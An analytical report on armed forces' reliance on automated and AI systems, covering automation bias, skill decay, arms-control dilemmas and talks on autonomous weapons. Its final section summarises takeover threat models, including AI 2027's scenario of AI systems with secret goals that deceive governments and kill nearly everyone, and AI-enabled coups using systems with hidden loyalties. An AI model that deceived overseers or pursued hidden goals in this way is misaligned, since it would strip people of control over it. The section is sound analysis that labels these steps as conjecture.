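Crews of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, made the opposite mistake in Iraq in 2003. Their batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified the aircraft as missiles. A Pentagon advisory board later blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including faults in the displays and operating rules.

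*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army used Patriot with how the US Navy used Aegis. The two systems have similar levels of automation. A crew can identify each aircraft itself, let the machine identify it, or let the machine fire unless somebody intervenes.

The army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Crews trained through rote drills and learned to react fast and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a soldier to approve the shot, and the soldier approved it. The navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it, and taught them that parts of the system might fail.

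CSET concluded that a force's doctrine and training can build automation bias into a crew or reduce it, but that neither approach prevents every disaster. Teaching sailors to doubt their equipment did not necessarily make them slower to shoot. A 1991 navy manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, but still required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

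A handful of accidents fifteen years apart is too little evidence to tell which service's approach is safer. Part of the difference may also come from the work itself, since an army battery waiting for ballistic missiles has less time to think than a ship watching a slow aircraft. But the navy's method has a clear advantage for a force that might have to work without automation, because sailors practise identification as part of their normal duties.

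*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, puts more weight on engineering, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. The faults in Patriot's displays support that view, since training cannot enable a soldier to check information that the screen does not show. But the army and the navy developed very different habits with similar machines, so a force's choices still matter after it has bought a system.

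### What pilots forget

Airline pilots are useful for studying skill decay because most learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising computers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience.

The researchers first took away the autopilot, and then the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Only two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised with both off. Even so, the pilots could read their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They strayed from their assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but in most phases of flight the differences were too small to rule out chance.

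The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. They had all learned to navigate with radio beacons but no longer practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
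| Staying above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the flight without a navigation error. Most still knew how to work the radio equipment. They made errors because they did not keep track of where they were and what had to happen next.

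Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the fault warnings and then made instruments fail. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, fifteen of the sixteen pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Similarly, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 shut off in 2009 after the speed readings became inconsistent, and the crew stalled the aircraft and crashed.

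This pattern agrees with research from 1971, in which newly trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their memory for procedures. American rules reflect this difference by letting a pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months before losing the right to fly on instruments.

The 2014 study tested only sixteen pilots and did not test them earlier in their careers, so its evidence of decay is indirect. Some of them may never have been good at diagnosing failures. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without the computers. Its most useful result for armed forces is the gap between kinds of skill, because that gap appeared within the same people. If it carries over to air defence, a gunner who has used an automated system for years might still aim and fire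 competently but struggle to work out which of forty tracks is an airliner. The automation had been doing that identification, and a mistake in it could kill hundreds of civilians.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulated flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspected that people keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing rather than just letting it run. The researchers were unsure whether anyone can keep paying attention for long to a machine that rarely fails.

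### Three months with AI in Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI itself comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to spot polyps during bowel examinations. Doctors there still did some examinations without the software, and the researchers measured how often these found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

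In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of unaided examinations (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point fall. If the fall is real and the two groups of patients were alike, then in about 60 of every 1,000 unaided examinations the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found before.

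The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most, and that each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas. Seasonal or other changes at the clinics could also have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. The drop was also larger in the centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Some of that may be chance, because a clinic that has an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three even if nothing else changes.

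Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to a machine that marked the polyps for them, and so looked less carefully without it. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* quotes the researchers describing a negative effect on the doctors' behaviour. The difference would matter to an army because a lapse of attention might disappear after a few weeks of manual work, while relearning a lost skill requires instructors.

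The review found no other direct study of the question in medicine. Evidence on trainees suggests the opposite effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of quality than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could have produced the result, but it is plausible that software that points out what beginners miss also teaches them to see it. Recruits might likewise learn faster with AI, as long as their instructors sometimes switch it off.

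None of these studies tested soldiers before and after they adopted AI. The West Point experiment measured cadets' trust in advice from a machine they had not used before. No published study yet shows how well a targeting team that has used Maven for a year works without it.

### The fence around Gaza

An army can also lose the ability to work without a system even if no soldier forgets any skills. This happens when commanders reassign people because the machines seem to have made them unnecessary.

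Israel completed a new barrier around Gaza in December 2021, costing about $1.1 billion. It combined a high fence with cameras, radars and an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnelling. Soldiers in control rooms watched the video and could remotely fire machine guns mounted on the fence. The *New York Times* reported in October 2023 that confidence in this system had encouraged commanders to keep fewer troops on the border.

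On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the cameras, communications towers and remote guns along the border fence. Its fighters then broke through in dozens of places. Iron Dome could shoot at rockets but not at men on foot. At the Nahal Oz base, the attackers killed more than fifty soldiers, including many unarmed observers who watched the border on screens.

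The Israeli military published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025. More than 5,000 people had crossed from Gaza in three waves, against fewer than 800 soldiers stationed along the border. Planners had prepared for, at worst, a raid by dozens of fighters at a few points. The inquiries found that the army had relied too heavily on the barrier and on the assumption that intelligence would warn it of an attack.

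But they put most of the blame on a misjudgement of Hamas. For years, senior officers had believed that its leaders feared a large war and preferred to govern Gaza in relative quiet, and had treated Gaza as a secondary front behind Iran and Hezbollah. More than a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault that included using drones against the cameras and automated guns, but officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. Observers on the border reported fighters training, and the night before the attack officials noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Commanders discussed the signs but did not raise the alarm.

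Misjudging Hamas looks like a more important cause than relying on the fence. If commanders had relied on the fence but understood Hamas, they would probably have sent reinforcements that night, and the attack would have met a much stronger defence. If they had misread Hamas but had no modern fence, they would still have needed soldiers to stop smaller raids, though perhaps not nearly enough to stop thousands of attackers. Reliance on the fence made the misjudgement far more damaging, because few people were close enough to take over once the cameras stopped working.

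Confidence in the barrier may also have strengthened the misjudgement, since officers who think a fence will hold have less reason to take an invasion plan seriously. The inquiries' findings are not enough to determine how large this effect was. The army was also investigating itself, and a panel of retired officers later judged several of the inquiries inadequate.

### Back to the sextant

A force can recover a skill it has abandoned, as the US Naval Academy did with celestial navigation. For generations the academy taught officers to find their position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. A good navigator can get within a mile or two this way, while GPS is accurate to a few metres. The academy began to drop the subject in the late 1990s but restored it in 2015 for fear that an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

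Celestial navigation was easy to bring back because the method still worked, textbooks explained it, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. The new course took only a few hours, which is enough to explain the method but probably not to make anyone reliable at it in bad weather. Evidence from pilots suggests that navigation is the kind of skill that fades without regular practice.

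The navy also kept using GPS, and revived celestial navigation only as a backup because the risk of losing the satellites had grown. Even so, a crew that can navigate by the stars can more easily do without GPS. Manual air defence would be harder to revive, because drones and missiles change every year and old textbooks cover aircraft no longer in use.

### What practice without AI would cost

Some manual practice takes little extra effort. In quiet hours, an air-defence crew could decide what each track is before looking at the system's answer, much as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would let them practise identification and check the system at the same time. They would have no time for this during a large raid.

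Full rehearsals take more staff time, especially when AI has replaced a large staff. According to the assessment quoted earlier, about 20 people using Maven can match a targeting cell of more than 2,000. If the army gave each of the other 1,980 one week of practice a year so that they could return to the old method, the practice would take about 38 years of working time annually, nearly twice as much as the 20-person cell works. A commander would reasonably ask for something smaller, such as a manual team of 100 that could handle only the most urgent targets.

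The studies of pilots suggest that crews should spend limited practice time mostly on identifying tracks and diagnosing faults, and less on operating the controls. The faults also have to be unfamiliar. In the 2014 study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Simulators could supply more variety without taking a battery out of service. An army could also copy the rule for instrument flying and withdraw the qualification of any crew that has not worked by hand in the past six months.

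American forces practise working without some technologies. Army units learn to navigate with a map and compass, and training centres jam GPS during exercises. There is much less public evidence of drills in which a headquarters loses its AI, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy discourages such drills.

Ukrainian drone units have to fly manually every day because most of their drones seem to have no AI guidance. Their manual skills may therefore hold up better than those of an army that flies mostly AI-guided drones. A ceasefire would end that daily practice, and Ukraine would have to fund training to replace it.

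## Can rivals stand their systems down together?

An army may keep an AI defence system because a rival has a similar one, even if it could do without the system and still has crews who can do the work by hand. This competition can lead two states to keep their systems when both would be safer if neither had them.

### Why both sides keep their systems

In a hypothetical example, two neighbours, A and B, have fought a war, and each now has an AI system that can find targets and send drones at them within minutes. Each must choose whether to keep its system or stand it down. If one keeps its system while the other stands down, the first gets 4, because it could then win any fight, and the other gets 1. If both stand down, each gets 3, because they save money and no longer risk two fast systems turning a border incident into a war. If both keep their systems, each gets 2. The numbers are invented,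 and the table lists A's result first.

| | B stands down | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A stands down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A keeps** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stands down, A gets 4 by keeping its system and 3 by giving it up. If B keeps its system, A gets 2 by keeping its own and 1 by giving it up. Keeping is one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore keep their systems and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stood down. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

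The rivals' problem differs from the lock-in in the battery example, where the army kept its system because going back to manual work cost too much. Both states would keep their systems even if going back cost nothing. Retraining gunners would not help, and neither would a simple promise to stand down, because each state does better by breaking it.

Inspections might help. Suppose inspectors catch a state that secretly keeps its system with probability *p*, and the other state then brings its own system back, which leaves the cheat with 2. On average, cheating pays

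4 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 4 − 2*p*

Honesty yields 3, so the agreement holds only if *p*, the chance of detecting cheating, is greater than one half. Cheating yields an expected 3.4 when *p* is 30%, which will tempt both states, but only 2.6 when *p* is 70%.

This assumes that inspectors catch the cheat immediately. If the cheat keeps its advantage for a quarter of the period before inspectors find out, *p* has to exceed two thirds. If they take half the period, cheating is no worse than honesty even when detection is certain. The honest state also has to restore its own system quickly, or the cheat keeps its advantage after inspectors expose it, but a system that an army can restore in days is also easy to restore in secret.

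### When the dilemma is milder

A security dilemma exists when the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, because each side has reason to strike first and no way to show that it won't. If defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without alarming others.

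A strong defence reduces what a state can gain by keeping its system when its rival stands down. If that gain falls from 4 to 3.5, *p* only has to exceed one third. If it falls below 3, neither state wants to cheat on an agreement, though each might still keep its system if it expects the other to. If the gain rises to 12, *p* has to exceed 90%.

A ship's close-in gun threatens almost nobody ashore, so a navy can decide whether to keep one without considering what its rivals do. The same is mostly true of Iron Dome. But defences can also protect an attacking force, as anti-aircraft missiles did when Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal in October 1973. Maven is harder to classify as defensive, because it can rank targets for an invasion as easily as for a counter-attack. Ukraine's small drones mainly stop Russian infantry, while its Hornets can strike far behind the front.

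Two states might agree to give up the long-range systems and keep the short-range ones. That would be a smaller step than standing everything down, but each would lose less if the other cheated.

### Can inspectors see autonomy?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could check many of each other's promises by satellite. In 1983 American intelligence found a radar the size of an office block under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. For an object that large, the chance of detection, *p*, was close to 1.

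Autonomy is much harder to see. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a pilot's approval for each attack. An owner could install the restricted software for an inspection and replace it afterwards. Watching the drone fly would not show whether it is autonomous either, since a pilot and a computer can steer it along the same path. States also have a legitimate reason to refuse inspections, because anyone who learns how a system recognises its targets can learn how to fool it.

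Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A state would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, then give an international body a short code computed from the record. Inspectors investigating a suspicious strike could ask for the record and check it against the code, which would no longer match if anyone had changed the record. The method could show that a person controlled a particular attack, but not that the weapon lacked an autonomous mode that could be used in the next war.

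Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested other options in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), including limits on the physical features of AI-enabled weapons or on the computing infrastructure behind them. Inspectors can measure a drone's size or count its warheads without reading its code. But limits on physical features would also apply to human-piloted drones, so states would have to give up more than autonomy. They would also do little to restrict decision-support software, which an army can run in an ordinary data centre. Satellite photographs of the building would not show whether the machines inside are ordering spare parts or choosing targets.

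Nobody has measured *p* for military software. It is probably well below one half for an autonomous mode that an engineer can switch on in minutes, and it may be well above one half for large hardware. Agreements that limit the number or range of drones therefore look more workable than agreements that limit what the drones' computers may decide.

### Showing restraint without showing the code

A state might instead try to convince its rival that it does not want to cheat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this if it developed AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. Much of the paper's reasoning also applies to withdrawing existing weapons after a war, though that is not its subject.

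Spending money is a poor way for a state to show good intentions. An aggressive state will also pay, because it gains more than a peaceful one when a rival drops its guard. A public promise is more useful because breaking it damages the state's reputation, but that damage has to outweigh the gain from breaking it. Patell and Guest add that a promise made today may not hold once the state has become much stronger or has new leaders. In the game, greater strength raises the gain from being the only state to keep its system, and the *p* needed for an agreement rises towards 1.

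A state could also try to make cheating impossible by building AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or refuses to use them. Its rivals would then have to believe that the AI systems they know about have these limits, and that the state has no others. Patell and Guest think that ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country, to check for secret data centres. This could find the machines needed to train a very large model, but not the guidance program of an attack drone, which runs on a small computer inside the drone.

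Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits. A state would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize them after a violation. If a state that inspectors caught cheating in the stand-down game also lost a deposit worth 2, *p* would only have to exceed one quarter. The parties would still have to agree on the size of the deposit and when to return it, and a strong enough state might take it back by force. They say this idea is far outside current national security policy.

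They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would create the difference between defensive and offensive weapons that Jervis thought so useful. But software would have to judge what counts as an attack, and rivals would have to trust that nobody had changed that software.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure of each other's plans, since a modest increase in confidence may then be enough to prevent a war. Similarly, two states recovering from a war might need only enough confidence to cut their systems by a third, and could cut further if nothing bad happened.

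### The ban on anti-personnel mines

Anti-personnel mines provide the longest test of whether states can give up an automatic weapon. A mine explodes when a person comes near or touches it, and can still do so decades after a war. The Ottawa Convention, signed in December 1997 and in force since March 1999, prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mines already laid on their territory, though they can ask for more time for clearance.

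The convention's ban depends on whether a weapon is triggered automatically, not on the explosive it contains. It allows a soldier to set off a Claymore, a small charge that fires steel balls in one direction, but not to rig it to a tripwire. Inspectors who found a Claymore in a warehouse could not tell how its owner planned to trigger it, just as they could not tell from a drone's body whether it chooses its own targets.

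The *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by the campaign for the ban, reports that members of the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It estimates that the world's stocks have fallen from about 160 million in 1999 to fewer than 50 million. By the mid-2010s it found new use by only a handful of governments each year, mostly ones that had never joined the treaty. Greece and Ukraine, however, missed their deadlines for destroying stocks by many years.

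Members achieved this with weak inspections. They report on their own stocks every year and can send a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation, but they have mostly relied on discussion. Such a low *p* should have ruined the agreement if mines gave a cheat a large advantage, but for most members they did not. A country that expects no invasion gains little from a hidden stock, and an army without anti-personnel mines still has artillery, anti-vehicle mines and charges that soldiers set off themselves. Public disgust at the civilian casualties also increased the damage that a secret stock could do to a government's reputation.

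In Korea the advantage looked larger. In the 1997 negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, arguing that mines would slow a North Korean attack on Seoul, which is about 50 kilometres from the border. The other states refused, and the United States never joined the treaty. President Obama gave up the use of these mines everywhere except Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. South Korea has not joined either. Although the armistice dates from 1953, North Korea still has a very large army across the border, so the mines are poor evidence that a weapon can stay in use after the threat has passed.

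The two Koreas briefly stood down some of their border defences together. Under a military agreement of September 2018, they cleared mines from the Joint Security Area, where their soldiers face each other, and each withdrew from eleven guard posts. That December, teams crossed the border to inspect the other side's work. South Korean auditors later questioned whether these inspections had established that the underground parts of the North's posts were out of use. In November 2023 the South suspended part of the agreement after the North launched a spy satellite. The North then abandoned the agreement and began to rebuild its posts. So *p* may have been lower than it seemed, even though the posts were concrete buildings and each side had let the other's inspectors in.

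### Five states take their mines back

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been members of the Ottawa Convention for about twenty years. Finland and Poland had been members since 2012 and had each destroyed about a million mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. Withdrawal takes six months from formal notice. It took effect for the Baltic states on 27 December 2025, for Finland on 10 January 2026 and for Poland on 20 February 2026.

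None of the five states that left the landmine ban treaty did so because another member had cheated. Russia had never joined, kept an estimated 26 million mines and used them heavily in Ukraine. The five had given up their mines without Russia doing the same, and had accepted this because they thought a Russian invasion unlikely. Better inspections would not have kept them in, since Russia had made no commitments to inspect. For an agreement on AI systems, whether the most feared rival joins may matter more than how good the inspections are.

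Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention, so a dangerous neighbour does not by itself determine whether a country leaves. Their shared border is short and in the far north, and the Norwegian government thought it important to uphold the ban.

Ukraine, also a member, could not withdraw in the usual way, because if a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, which other members said the text did not allow. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the wartime rule, but a state under attack may ignore it.

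The five withdrawals show that a state can give up an automatic weapon in earnest and still take it back later. The Baltic states did without these mines for two decades and reversed course only when the threat changed. Mines are also fairly easy to readopt, and a Polish deputy defence minister said in December 2025 that Poland would start making them again. A state would lose more by giving up an AI targeting system, because its models and data would go out of date, so it might hesitate longer before doing so.

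### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group finished in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with international law. Russia, the United States and some others insisted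 on changes, and the final version leaves out design and development, predictability and traceability. Dropping traceability makes verification harder, because a scheme like Gubrud and Altmann's depends on records that trace each attack to a person.

Support for action is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. One won 152 votes in December 2023 and another won 166 a year later. The United States voted for both, then against a similar resolution in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a new resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

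The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. Seven states had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. In the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone from the text.

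The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

| State or group | Position at the November 2026 conference | Reported by |
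|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed negotiations on binding rules | Los Angeles Times |
| China, Iran, Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or were open to one | Antena 3 |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Preferred a non-binding agreement | Antena 3 |
| United States, Israel | Opposed binding rules | Reuters |
| Russia | Opposed binding rules and refused even the word "negotiate" | Reuters, Løvold |

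About 100 states wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The positions of the larger European states are less clear than the table suggests. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026), a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*, says European and NATO states in general were open to a protocol.

Accounts of the American role differ too. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

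China's openness to a ban may mean less than it seems. In a 2022 paper to the CCW, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, cannot be stopped after launch and can change their own behaviour through learning. Few weapons in service fit that description, so China could accept a ban on them and give up almost nothing.

Some observers want to leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997. Russia could not veto that treaty, but it probably would not join it either, and its neighbours would again have to decide whether to risk standing their systems down alone.

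None of the published proposals seems to require states to withdraw autonomous weapons after a conflict. The experts' 2025 drafts would limit the targets, area and duration of an attack. Like the American rules on deactivation, those limits apply while a weapon is in use, so a state could obey them for years after a war without giving up any of these weapons.

The CCW's own rules on mines go further. A protocol that members amended in 1996 requires them to clear minefields, or else mark, fence and guard them, "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". Russia, the United States, China and Israel have all accepted it. The requirement covers mines in the ground but not those in warehouses, so an equivalent rule for AI might make an army remove its autonomous weapons from the border but would let it keep them in storage.

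## Could more capable AI make reliance impossible to reverse?

So far, giving up an AI defence system has taken no more money or time than a state could spare. The army in the battery example needed $60 million to restore its manual crew, and the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude. Some researchers think that more capable AI could make the change so expensive or slow that no government would attempt it.

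A state whose people have forgotten how to do the work may still be able to go back, since its army can keep the AI running while it trains new crews. Going back is much harder if the work has become too fast or too complicated for any person, however well trained. The state can then give up the AI only if it also gives up the task, finds another way to protect itself, or gets its enemies to give up the weapons that make the speed necessary.

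The predictions below involve several steps, and the strength of the evidence varies from step to step. "Observed" means the step has already happened somewhere, "plausible" means there is indirect evidence for it, and "conjecture" means it depends on technology or behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

### When AI sets the pace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that people could lose control of AI without any rebellion by the machines. Most of their argument is about companies, which have to adopt AI because their competitors do. Applied to an army, it runs as follows:

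1. Armies with AI start to act faster than armies without it. (Observed. Maven can draw up a new target list within minutes of an attack.)
2. Only more AI can keep up with that speed, so each army hands over further tasks. (Plausible. Jamming pushed Ukrainian drone makers towards AI guidance, although they also turned to fibre-optic cable.)
3. Soldiers lose the skills they would need to work without it. (Plausible. The best evidence comes from pilots and doctors.)
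4. Removing the AI would leave the country open to defeat. (Plausible for a single defence such as Iron Dome, conjecture for a whole army.)
5. People stay formally in command but no longer make the important decisions. (Conjecture.)

A long chain of steps like this is less likely than it seems. If each of the last four steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching step 5 would be about 24%. But a country would already be in trouble at step 4, and the chance of reaching that step would be about 34%.

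Step 2 assumes that the faster army wins. That is true of air defence, where a slow crew lets drones through. It is less clear for a whole war, since fast American strikes on Iran had not produced a settlement by late November.

At step 4, Hendrycks and colleagues write that removing AI from the military "would endanger a nation's security", because a force without it would lose to one that had it. The danger depends on how long the changeover takes and how likely an attack is in the meantime. If an attack on an unprotected country would do $100 billion of damage and has a 2% chance of happening each year, three months without protection has an expected cost of $0.5 billion, and three years a cost of $6 billion. Lost skills therefore make leaving much more dangerous if they lengthen the changeover this much. In a firm peace, with the chance of attack at 0.2% a year, the expected cost of three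 years would be only $0.6 billion. The country could also avoid most of the risk by running both systems during the changeover. Skill loss alone is therefore unlikely to make reliance permanent unless the threat stays high or the state can't afford to run both.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless advise states to put AI into weapons and, carefully, into command systems, because falling behind a rival would also be dangerous. A government that took this advice would be carrying out step 2. Their main safeguard is deterrence: states would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. Such threats might stop a race to build the most powerful systems, but they would not make anyone withdraw the AI that armies already use.

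### A state that needs fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from a government's relationship with its own citizens:

1. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. (Observed, although it is hard to say how much this need explains.)
2. AI takes over much of the work of soldiers, police and officials. (Plausible. Ukraine already uses drones to make up for a shortage of infantry.)
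3. Governments then have less reason to listen to their citizens. (Plausible.)
4. Citizens can no longer make a government give up its AI, even by revolting. (Conjecture.)

Hendrycks and colleagues explain why a government might be afraid to give up its AI. There may also be nobody who can force it to, as Kulveit and colleagues explain. If the army were largely automated, far fewer soldiers and families would be there to press for demobilisation as Americans did in 1946.

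To support step 3, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to give them less say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, which made it less dependent on ordinary citizens, but they kept the vote. A government that needs its people less may still have to obey its courts and win elections, at least while those institutions are strong.

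Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power by force has so far needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 members of the Soviet leadership tried to seize power, but commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated forces that obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle, as would systems with a secret loyalty built in by a developer. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* extends the argument to officials, warning that "nobody will be left to refuse or slow-roll unlawful or anti-democratic orders". It adds that AI companies are badly placed to notice abuses, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

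Soldiers' refusals are not a dependable safeguard either. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and his troops went in anyway. Soldiers have sometimes stopped coups by refusing orders. That machines could carry out a coup is still conjecture, since no country has automated forces able to hold a capital. If one did, its leader would have little reason to withdraw them at the end of a foreign war, because they would still be protecting him from his own citizens.

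The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, combines this loss of control with an arms race. In the worse of its two endings, American officials decide not to slow down because they fear that China will overtake them. AI systems with secret goals of their own then use the race to persuade both governments to build AI-controlled robots and weapons. The two countries eventually agree to end the race, but the AI systems shape the agreement and later kill nearly everyone.

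*AI 2027* describes a threat that passes on paper without people regaining control. Reliance could also persist without hostile machines. If an army uses AI to judge how dangerous its enemies are, the AI also influences whether the army thinks it can do without AI. A program trained on wartime data might keep classifying routine exercises as preparations for attack. This is plausible, and an army could guard against it by having people who don't use the program make their own assessment. Deliberate deception on the scale described in *AI 2027* is conjecture.

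### Cyber defence has no peacetime

A peace treaty stops missiles but not the criminals and spies who break into computers, so the usual test of whether reliance outlasts a threat may never apply to cyber defence.

Cyberattacks have been getting faster. The American security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they break into to another on the same network. In its 2026 report, the average for 2025 was 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defences and sees only some of the world's break-ins, but its figures give a rough idea of what human defenders can still do. An analyst who takes 20 minutes to read an alert and act on it would stop the average intruder but not the fastest.

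Attackers have also begun to hand more of their work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the passwords Claude listed as found sometimes did not work.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, because these often run old software that operators can't update without interrupting service. Some flaws go unfixed for years, and an attacker needs to find only one that the defender hasn't dealt with.

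It is plausible that people will be too slow to defend some networks without AI, but this is less alarming than the equivalent problem with weapons. If a program detects a possible break-in, it can disconnect a single computer, and a person can reconnect that computer an hour later if the alarm was false. Some of the benefit also remains after the AI is gone, because repaired flaws stay repaired. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 software flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them.

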